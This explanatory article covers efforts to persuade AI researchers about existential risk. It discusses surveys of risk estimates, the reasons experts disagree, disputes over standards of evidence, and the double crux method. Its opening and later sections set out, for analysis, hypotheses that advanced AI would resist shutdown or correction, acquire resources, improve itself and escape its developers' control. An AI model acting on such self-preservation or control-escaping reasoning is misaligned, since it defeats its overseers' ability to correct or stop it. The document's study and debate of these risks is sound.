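# Persuading AI Researchers and Colleagues About Existential Risk

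## Who is trying to persuade whom, and of what?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's future. For more than a decade, people worried about this risk have tried to convince the researchers who build AI systems to take it seriously. The first people to try were mostly philosophers, a few computer scientists and the staff of small nonprofits. Many of the people worried about the risk now work at the companies they worry about. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the risk that AI progress outruns anyone's ability to understand or control it. In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in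 the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

### The argument for concern

The case for existential risk from AI rests mostly on two ideas. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers intend. Developers train a neural network until it scores well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. A good score is compatible with many different underlying aims, some of which produce unintended behaviour only in situations that didn't arise in training. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as self-preservation and gaining resources. A system that aims to prove theorems and one that aims to sell shoes would both do worse if switched off and better with more computers and money, so either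 could have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources without being hostile to people.

The basic argument is that building AI much more capable than its overseers, with anything like present methods, risks a permanent catastrophe. Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy, persuasion and the design of better AI, and they may succeed. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system has the goals its designers intended. If its goals are wrong, it has a reason to resist correction and to take control of resources that people need. A system that capable could do both, and people would not get a second chance.

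Researchers dispute every sentence of that paragraph, and not everyone who worries about existential risk accepts all of it. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, entered the field largely because of the risk, but was never quite convinced that a superintelligent system would necessarily want to take over. He thought people might recklessly or negligently build one that did, or that competition might push them to gradually replace themselves with AI.

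### From possibility to action

Someone who makes this case to a colleague could be asking for agreement to any of four claims:

1. Possibility: AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and nothing we know rules it out.
2. Likelihood: the chance is high enough to matter.
3. Priority: the problem deserves attention and money ahead of some things that get them now.
4. Action: the listener should do something about it, such as changing research topic, joining or leaving an employer, or signing a statement.

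Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next, because each needs another premise. It is easy to grant that a catastrophe is possible. To think it likely enough to matter, the listener needs a reason to believe the mechanism would really operate and a view about how small a chance is still too large. People in the field call a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe their p(doom), or risk estimate. Two researchers who both put it at 2% can still disagree about whether 2% matters. One might multiply it by eight billion lives and get 160 million expected deaths, while the other objects that the 2% was invented, so the result is too.

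The priority of existential risk depends on what it is compared with. A listener might accept a risk estimate of 10% but believe that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. Or they might think that harms already under way deserve higher priority. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes critics who say that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. The decision to act also depends on the listener's circumstances, such as what they would have to give up and whether their contribution would make any difference. Two researchers with identical risk estimates might choose opposite actions, with one joining a frontier lab to work on safety and the other resigning from it.

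A survey on a neighbouring subject shows the gap between disapproving of something and acting on it. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019 (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). When asked about other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 58% were strongly opposed, but only 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation decided to do such work. Those answers are also only predictions, and it is easier to say in a questionnaire that you would resign than to do it.

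The four claims don't strictly build on one another, either. A student may take up alignment research because the problems are interesting, without believing that catastrophe is likely. An employee may sign a statement out of deference, adopting its conclusion because of who holds it without assessing the reasons. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may rank the problem higher than someone who puts it at 30% but thinks it hopeless. What people do is therefore weak evidence of what they believe, and vice versa.

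Testing whether persuasion works requires separate measurements of changes in belief (such as a new risk estimate), priority (a new view of what the field or governments should attend to) and action. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled an audience at Harvard about belief and priority separately. They asked for a probability, then asked whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, using the wording of a well-known public statement from 2023. They did not ask whether anyone planned to act.

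### The early years

Krueger's 2026 memoir describes the first attempts at persuasion. It is the account of one participant, who was on the same side of the argument throughout.

In 2012 Krueger watched an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that now dominates AI. He had thought human-level AI was at least a century away, but the course led him to conclude that it might be a couple of decades away. The next year he went to Montreal to study in the group of another pioneer, Yoshua Bengio. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it. Mostly they hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and the others at the table looked at him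 as if he were crazy. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the subject had been taboo for most of his time in the field.

Some senior people were already speaking out. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the main AI textbook, raised the risk on a conference panel in 2013. In April 2014 he published an article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, and a few months later the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public. According to Krueger, virtually all AI researchers found the resulting press coverage ignorant and annoying, and engaged with the topic only because they felt they had to defend themselves. Deep learning researchers dismissed Russell as belonging to "good old-fashioned AI", the tradition that came before theirs, but that objection doesn't address his argument.

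Other replies did engage with the argument, but they differed in which of the four claims they accepted. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared worrying about the risk to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". Taken literally, this means that the problem might one day be real but doesn't deserve attention now. Bengio at first put the concern down to people reading too much science fiction, and an email thread in his group ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Bengio soon accepted that the concern was valid and that a few people should probably think about it, but he thought there were more pressing problems. Krueger had persuaded him that the risk was possible, but not that it was a priority. Bengio has since become one of the best-known advocates of taking the risk seriously. Krueger also remembers Bengio pointing out that whales have bigger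 brains than people and aren't superintelligent. He cites this as typical of the other side's poor arguments, though as an opponent he may not be the best source for its good ones.

By 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper, and a first workshop on the subject at a leading machine learning conference had given AI safety some legitimacy, and open mockery became rarer. Krueger found the new reaction more puzzling. He would tell a stranger at a conference that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, and the stranger would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. When he asked whether they were at all worried, they would answer that they mostly thought about their own research area. He compares this to the tact people show to a member of a cult. Krueger says he still doesn't know whether the strangers disbelieved him and were too polite to say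 so, or half agreed but saw no consequence for themselves.

### What researchers say when asked

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has tried to find out what the field thinks by surveying authors from leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People usually cite the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which collected answers from 2,778 researchers. On the plainest version of the extinction question, 1,321 of them gave the probability that future AI advances would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives the share who saw at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction as 37.8% to 51.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum*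 (2025) lists estimates from well-known individuals that range from below 0.01%, for the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

These opinions date from October 2023. The same respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Kestin and Soares point out that since the survey, AI systems have become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had expected. AI Impacts had not yet released the results of its 2024 round when it published its *FAQ* on the surveys in 2025. The old figure is still in use because no newer one has replaced it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, published in November 2026, uses the 1,321 answers as its human benchmark.

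One reason for caution about the 5% median is that answers varied with the wording of the question. AI Impacts assigned respondents at random to one of three versions. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%, with a mean of 14.4%. Asking about a catastrophe caused by human *inability to control* AI raised the median to 10%. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than catastrophe from all of them. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to imagine. People also answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

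In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues first gave one group of respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's extinction estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest, which would be odd if reflecting on small probabilities greatly lowered people's estimates. That reply seems fair as far as it goes, but the study still suggests reading the 5% as "small, and not negligible" rather than as a measurement. AI Impacts also concedes that respondents may have had outcomes other than literal extinction in mind.

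The other difficulty is that worried researchers may be more likely to respond, which would inflate the figures. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 15% took part, and Scientific American published the charge that the survey exaggerates the risk. AI Impacts has a decent defence. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", it paid respondents, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the matter little or very little thought, the median estimate of the risk was still 5%.

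That last check is good evidence that enthusiasts don't account for the median, but it is weaker evidence about the mean. If a tenth of the respondents were committed worriers who averaged 60%, they alone would contribute 6 of the 16.2 points. The check also can't detect people who don't respond because they think the whole exercise is misguided. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to give their reasons, and two of the twelve who did so said, among other things, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that motive is. Some of the known bias lowers the risk estimates, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates.

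A larger survey seems to contradict all this. A team at University College London questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers, and in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says the survey "suggests not". The team complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the range of views in the field, Tech Brew (2025) reported. AI Impacts, admittedly a rival, puts the survey's response rate at 4%. Still, both results may be roughly right, because a researcher can give a 5% chance of catastrophe when asked for a number and never mention it when asked what concerns them about AI. AI Impacts itself has the impression that researchers commonly worry more about other things.

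Researchers support giving AI safety more priority than their risk estimates would suggest. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of researchers wanted the field to prioritize AI safety more than it did, compared with 47% in 2016. The definition of safety changed between the two surveys, which may account for some of the rise. It was also broad enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, which a researcher could want while thinking talk of extinction absurd.

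*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports the newest result, a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is much more support than a median risk estimate of 5% might have suggested. But it can't be converted into a risk estimate, because a researcher might want a slower pace to avoid a small chance of extinction, or to protect jobs or security. Nor does supporting a slowdown mean that a researcher has decided to stop working on frontier AI.

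## Why do AI researchers disagree about the risk?

Well-known AI researchers' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty, although they can all read the same papers and try the same models. Less famous experts are divided too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts rated the harm they expected from AI. Their median scores clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

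Researchers who doubt the risk may not have come across the arguments for it. Or they may know the arguments but have a different kind of AI in mind, or distrust the kind of reasoning that makes AI look dangerous. How to persuade them depends on which is true. People who don't know the arguments need a reading list, and people who picture AI differently need a discussion of how future systems will work. People who distrust the reasoning won't be persuaded by more of it, and may want experiments instead.

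### Do sceptics know the arguments?

The most convenient explanation for people worried about the risk is that sceptics know too little about it, because this implies that sceptics would change their minds if they read more. Field (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people who had worked or published in machine learning, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, and 111 (about 10%) answered. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

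Field asked how well the respondents knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it.) By the same measure, 47% knew the alignment problem and 23% knew scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. But many respondents didn't know the more specialised machine learning concepts either, and 41% had never heard of Markov random fields, a standard type of statistical model, or knew only the name. It seems fairly normal for researchers not to know terms from outside their own specialty.

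People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated", but the correlation was weak (r = −0.23), and familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The result for scalable oversight appears stronger but rests on a small group. Of those who knew the concept, 15% thought that people can always turn off AI that behaves badly, against 41% of the rest. Only about 25 people (23% of the sample) knew it, so the 15% represents about four people.

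Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from disagreement with its premises. That may be true, but the correlation between reading the research and worrying about AI doesn't show it. People who already find dangerous AI plausible have more reason to read about it than people who find it silly, so those who have read more could be more worried even if the reading didn't cause their worry.

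The safety researchers make the correlation even harder to interpret. Their fellowship probably attracted people who were already concerned and then taught them the vocabulary. The group's survey scores almost certainly come from only seven people, because all nine averages are multiples of one-seventh. If those seven knew instrumental convergence well, as one would expect, a rough calculation suggests that the gap between them and everyone else would produce a correlation of around −0.2, even if the concept made no difference to the other respondents.

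Field also found, in the same data, that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. A sceptic would make the same mistake by concluding that people worry because they don't understand how the systems work.

Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Just over half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. That is more than twice the share who had a fair knowledge of instrumental convergence, the standard argument for expecting such drives.

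An experiment is a better test than a correlation, and Field ran a small one. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and rated the statements again. The texts were:

- an excerpt about alignment by Stuart Russell
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that is mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
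- a control, which was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI that didn't mention existential risk.

Eighty-seven people completed this part. Their answers became slightly more concerned, but Field found no statistically significant effect, and the four texts did about equally well. Readers liked Russell's excerpt best.

Field takes the small shifts as evidence that experts hold robust worldviews. They may, but with about 22 readers per text, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Less than five minutes of reading is also hardly a fair test of an argument to which Bostrom gave a whole book, and Field didn't check whether anyone thought differently a month later.

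Researchers who know the arguments well and remain unpersuaded are better evidence against the ignorance explanation. *Why AI risk might be solved* summarises conversations with four researchers who expected the field to solve AI safety "by default". They were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought sudden jumps in capability unlikely. One of the four wrote the summary and a newsletter about alignment research, so a lack of reading does not explain that researcher's doubts.

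Others accept part of the case. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher interviewed in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, wanted AI safety to keep expanding as a field, but he also wanted the arguments "much more well analysed" before he would urge people to leave other good work for it. Ignorance probably explains some scepticism, such as the blank looks Krueger got in Montreal in 2013, but it doesn't explain Garfinkel's.

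### Tools and agents

Field drew the nine statements from objections that AI experts had raised in interviews with the researcher Vael Gates. Respondents who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". Respondents who expected AIs to have drives for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Both beliefs are part of what Field calls the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

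The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with each statement before the reading, and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
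|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
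| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The clusters group beliefs and don't divide the respondents neatly into two camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is a low threshold. Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Those views are compatible, since someone who puts the risk at 2% might be tired of hearing that it is 50% and still want colleagues to work on it.

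It would also be circular to explain opinions about the risk by a cluster that includes the opinion that the risk is overstated. The statements about how AI will behave are more informative, and the group averages on them are a little surprising. Safety researchers agreed only slightly more than the others that AI will develop drives for self-preservation, but the groups differed far more on the statement about the off switch. If seven people are any guide, safety researchers stand out less for believing that AI will resist control than for believing that it will succeed. Answers about the off switch also varied with people's hopes for AGI. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted anyone to build it rated it 1.8.

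Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) reached a compatible result in *Why They Disagree* from very different material, interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They used language models to break guests' arguments into premises and sort these into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and values. Then they paired optimists' arguments with pessimists' and looked for conflicting premises. On existential risk, the conclusions were incompatible in 82% of 9,182 pairs, compared with 37% in the debate about jobs. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts and differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs.

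Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, are near opposite ends of the range of risk estimates. LeCun argues that an AI trying to manipulate someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart. He adds that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history, and that new advances in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argues that guaranteeing permanent safety would be like writing the most complex software ever without a single bug and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a failure. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. They also seem to make different assumptions, since LeCun's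 defence needs assistants that reliably work for their owners, which Yampolskiy doubts anyone can guarantee.

Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of researchers, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them. The language models also had to supply premises that guests left unstated, although two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. About a third of the causal premises were unstated, compared with a tenth of the factual ones. People who argue about AI risk therefore often leave out the causal beliefs they disagree about.

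Researchers seem to picture AI differently, some as a tool and others as an agent, and the difference is directly relevant to the risk. The reason for the difference is less clear. Motivated reasoning, or judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants, could affect either group.

### What counts as evidence

Two people can understand an argument the same way and still disagree about whether that kind of argument is worth anything. In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt contrasts two approaches to AI safety, Engineering and Philosophy. Researchers who take the Engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or minor ones that will probably get worse. Those who take the Philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems, and are willing to use thought experiments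 that would be implausible with present ones. The best known of these is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI that sacrifices everything else to make paperclips.

Engineers and philosophers, in Steinhardt's sense, agree that AI systems with the wrong objectives are an important problem that is likely to grow. Engineers believe this because of cases like Facebook's recommender system, and philosophers because of conceptual arguments. But the philosophers are more confident, and think the problem could threaten humanity's existence. The two groups also care about different experiments. An engineer might work on the situations that confuse self-driving cars. A philosopher expects more data to fix those, and worries more about situations where people can't supply the right data even in principle.

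Steinhardt started out mostly on the Engineering side and came to think that neither approach was satisfactory. He argues against relying on Engineering alone by using the engineers' own evidence, the record of existing systems. Machine learning systems have changed in kind as well as in degree as they have grown, which is a reason to expect future systems to fail in ways that no present system does, perhaps too suddenly for researchers to wait for the failures before responding. His objection to Philosophy is that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about later ones. The first argument is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation, but showing that thought experiments do any better would require a record of cases in which they correctly predicted such changes.

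Conservative epistemology, a stricter form of the engineer's attitude, means giving little weight to theoretical arguments without direct empirical evidence. People who hold this view think that a chain of plausible steps about machines nobody has built provides almost no information, because a clever person can construct one for nearly any conclusion. They can believe this without predicting that AI will be harmless. If they are right, researchers are not reckless to keep their jobs despite such arguments.

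This might also explain why researchers can give a 5% or 10% chance of extinction and carry on as before. They give a number because they are asked for one, but it may not correspond to any belief they use to make decisions.

Some of the comments on the readings from Field's respondents are almost entirely about standards of evidence, which Field didn't measure. One respondent complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to predicting the future from a graph, saying nobody with "a scientific brain" would do that. More reading of the same kind wouldn't answer either complaint. Field published only a selection of comments, so we can't tell from them how common this attitude is.

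The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend it more carefully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that further research could tell us. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, before further measurements settled the question. They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so estimates of its risk are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor reject using such estimates to weigh the costs and benefits of a policy.

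The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in July 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes the distinction between speculative and non-speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor class nuclear war as non-speculative, but forecasters disagree widely about its likelihood too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and another quarter were above 40%.

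The group also recalls the first weeks of COVID-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described one school that extrapolated from the virus's growth in Wuhan and another that doubted the very bad scenarios because most of the world changes slowly most of the time. The second school's method was reasonable, but its conclusion was wrong. It is easy to choose an example in which the alarm proved right, and the group acknowledges this by mentioning the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which proved false. It replies that it is only asking people not to treat deep uncertainty as certainty that they are safe.

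That answer seems right, and it shows that "conservative" can mean two things. A conservative forecaster predicts that the river will reach about its usual height next spring, while a conservative engineer builds the dam for a flood. But the engineer has flood records to work from. The answer is a good argument against doing nothing, but a careful sceptic who distrusts every available estimate of AI risk still can't say how much to spend on prevention or which precautions would work.

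### Sceptics who expect powerful AI

Researchers can believe AI will be powerful and still be sceptical about existential risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they doubt that capabilities alone will decide what happens to society. They think how quickly AI affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change.

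Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions about AI by how seriously a person takes AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Many chief executives of AI companies are high on the first axis and low on the second, because they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same corner, because these critics see slower AI progress as the main way to stay safe. People who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them are in the opposite corner. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both axes, a position they say few people share.

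Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a critic replies that drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the critic about the bottleneck, but also ask how to make the trials faster. They take a similar approach to safety, favouring a broad set of defences that includes alignment, and they call society's resilience the most neglected of these. This is partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, whatever any single company does to make its own models safe.

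*AI as Normal Technology* presents a much better-informed version of the tool view. It objects to treating AI as akin to "a separate species". Its title led some readers to think that Narayanan and Kapoor expected little from the technology, so they had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

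The hardest case for them is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development by automating AI research. They take the possibility seriously and want to measure progress towards it. They object that most evaluations use tasks on which success is easy to verify, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In one of their tests, frontier AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them. The group plans to repeat such tests regularly with improved models, so future results could refute at least this part of its scepticism.

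The AI Futures Project's reply predates these tests, but it addresses the argument about bottlenecks. The group argues that the most aggressive adopters of a technology set the pace, rather than the most careful ones. Hospitals have been slow to install AI tools that predict sepsis, yet a study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for an institution to approve it. The most important adopters are the AI companies, which are skilled, lightly regulated and eager to use their own models for research. The group expected such use to start a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and thought the resulting superintelligence could then help remove the other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

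The evidence about doctors is weaker than it looks, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision. The point about AI companies is much stronger. Clinical trials may delay a cure, but they don't delay a company using its own models to build better ones, and an AI system that escapes its developers' control doesn't need a regulator's approval. The last step, that superintelligence would remove every other obstacle, assumes what Kapoor and colleagues dispute.

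The AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", and they have written that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another. Even so, the two sides disagree about a fairly specific question: whether AI can do open-ended research well enough to accelerate its own progress. Further experiments should settle that. If AI can, it will be much harder to find out in advance whether society's bottlenecks would still constrain it.

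## How does a conversation about cruxes work?

A crux is a belief that would change your conclusion if you changed your mind about it. For example, whether AI can do open-ended research is probably a crux in the dispute between the AI Futures Project and Kapoor and colleagues. A double crux is a crux for both sides of a disagreement, and people also use the name for the method of looking for one through conversation.

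The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed the method. Duncan Sabien (2017), an instructor there, published the first full description in *Double crux*, using the example of school uniforms. One person supports uniforms, believing they make it harder for rich and poor children to judge each other by their clothes, while the other opposes them, believing they don't. Suppose the supporter would stop supporting uniforms if they didn't have this effect, and the opponent would accept them if they did. Then whatever a study of uniforms finds, one of the two has already agreed to change their mind. CFAR counts this as a success even before anyone does the study, because the two people now agree about what the answer depends on.

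### The steps

Imagine two machine learning researchers, Anna and Ben. Anna thinks AI poses a serious existential risk and Ben doesn't. CFAR would have them start by making the disagreement concrete, replacing vague words with numbers or something they could observe. "Serious" might mean at least a 5% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. CFAR also prefers specific decisions to general principles, because it's easier to agree on how to spend the next $10,000 than on whether research matters more than advertising. Some disagreements end here, for instance if Ben thought "serious" meant "more likely than not". Eli Tyre, who has taught the method more than anyone else at CFAR, estimates in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* that about half of disagreements disappear once people get specific.

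If theirs doesn't, Anna and Ben each write down their cruxes, separately at first so that neither anchors on the other's list. Anna writes that AI will learn to do AI research without people, that nobody will be able to check what such a system is aiming at, and that some company will deploy it anyway. Ben writes that research takes a kind of judgment AI won't acquire for a very long time, and that governments clamp down on technologies that misbehave. When they compare lists, they find that they disagree about AI research and that the answer matters to both of their positions. They make this concrete too, in a claim we'll call c: by 2040, AI systems at some company will design and train their own successors with no human researchers involved.

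Each of them then imagines that c has turned out the other way and checks whether their view would change, a step CFAR calls "resonating". Ben pictures a company in 2040 sending its last human researcher home. If he still thinks governments would easily keep the result under control, c isn't his crux, or is only part of it. If c passes the test, they repeat the process with c as the disagreement until they reach something they can look up or test, such as how expert reviewers rate the papers AI agents write today.

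Tyre doesn't recommend following these steps in order. In his experience, people more often find a double crux by taking a point one of them has just made and asking whether it matters to the other. *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, his later guide, turns this into four moves for a facilitator and illustrates them with a deliberately silly example. Barbra says that nobody should drink tea because it causes cancer. The facilitator checks that this is what she means, then asks whether she would be fine with tea if it didn't cause cancer. Next, the facilitator asks Alex, who loves tea, whether he believes it causes cancer, and whether he would give it up if it did. If the four answers are yes, yes, no and yes, Barbra and Alex have found a double crux. In real conversations, at least one answer usually doesn't fit this pattern, and each move can take fifteen minutes.

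Double crux is easier when both people have learned it and agreed to use it. Someone who brings up extinction with a colleague over lunch is usually the only one of the two who knows the method. CFAR warns that a proposal to discuss the reasons underlying someone's beliefs sounds like a trap if they already feel attacked. It advises sincerely asking "What do you see that I don't?" and showing how one's own beliefs could turn out false. This is hard for anyone who set out to persuade. Double crux requires both people to offer cruxes, so a worried researcher who asks for Ben's and has none to offer in return is only looking for the most effective way to persuade Ben.

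Tyre thinks the method works best for two people who have to make a decision together. Colleagues who disagree about existential risk seldom have to, and can end the conversation without resolving their disagreement.

### Reasons that compel the speaker

A speaker can also set out their own cruxes for an audience. Buck Shlegeris did this in January 2020 in a talk to Stanford's club for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He was then working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the alignment problem, and he later published the talk as *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. He gave the argument "that compels me to work on AI safety", and said he didn't mean it as the argument that should compel anyone else.

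Shlegeris came across a simple version of the case for concern at about 15 and found it compelling for years before noticing how much it left out. For instance, if AI were 500 years away and another technology were going to transform the world in 20, nobody should be working on AI safety now. So he recommends writing down every step of the argument, even if the only justification for some steps is a question mark or that clever people believe them. He suggested that listeners could keep any argument from the talk that seemed good on its own and ignore what he believed overall.

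He gave five cruxes, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Crux | Probability | Product so far | A doubt that came up in the talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI would transform a world like today's | 95% | 95% | It would change little if it cost $500,000 an hour to run |
| It could plausibly arrive within 50 years, before any comparable upheaval | 60% | 57% | An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war might come first |
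| Technical work done in advance can help | 70% | 40% | People solve obvious problems anyway, and nobody needs to campaign for food on a spaceship to Mars |
| Developers will use good solutions | 70% | 28% | Software companies praise security and then neglect it |
| His own research is the right kind | 50% | 14% | He relied heavily on other people's judgment |

A student asked about that last doubt, wanting to know why Shlegeris trusted MIRI's leaders over Paul Christiano, who favoured a different kind of research. Shlegeris said that his skills suited MIRI better, and that he had considered Christiano and two people at MIRI all much smarter than himself, which made it "two to one". This is deference, and he admitted it didn't make him sound very virtuous, but his candour helped the students see how much weight to give that step.

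The talk presented five cruxes that its audience could dispute, and gave them little reason to feel recruited. Its weakness as persuasion is that other people may have different cruxes, even if they already agree with the conclusion. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that only the first two were cruxes for him. He thought safety research could also help by training people who will be ready when there is better evidence about what powerful AI looks like, by making the field credible enough that developers listen to it, and by showing which systems are risky so that fewer people build them. Shlegeris agreed that these routes were plausible. If a sceptic proved that today's technical results will be useless by the time AGI arrives, Shlegeris should reconsider his job, but Shah would not need to.

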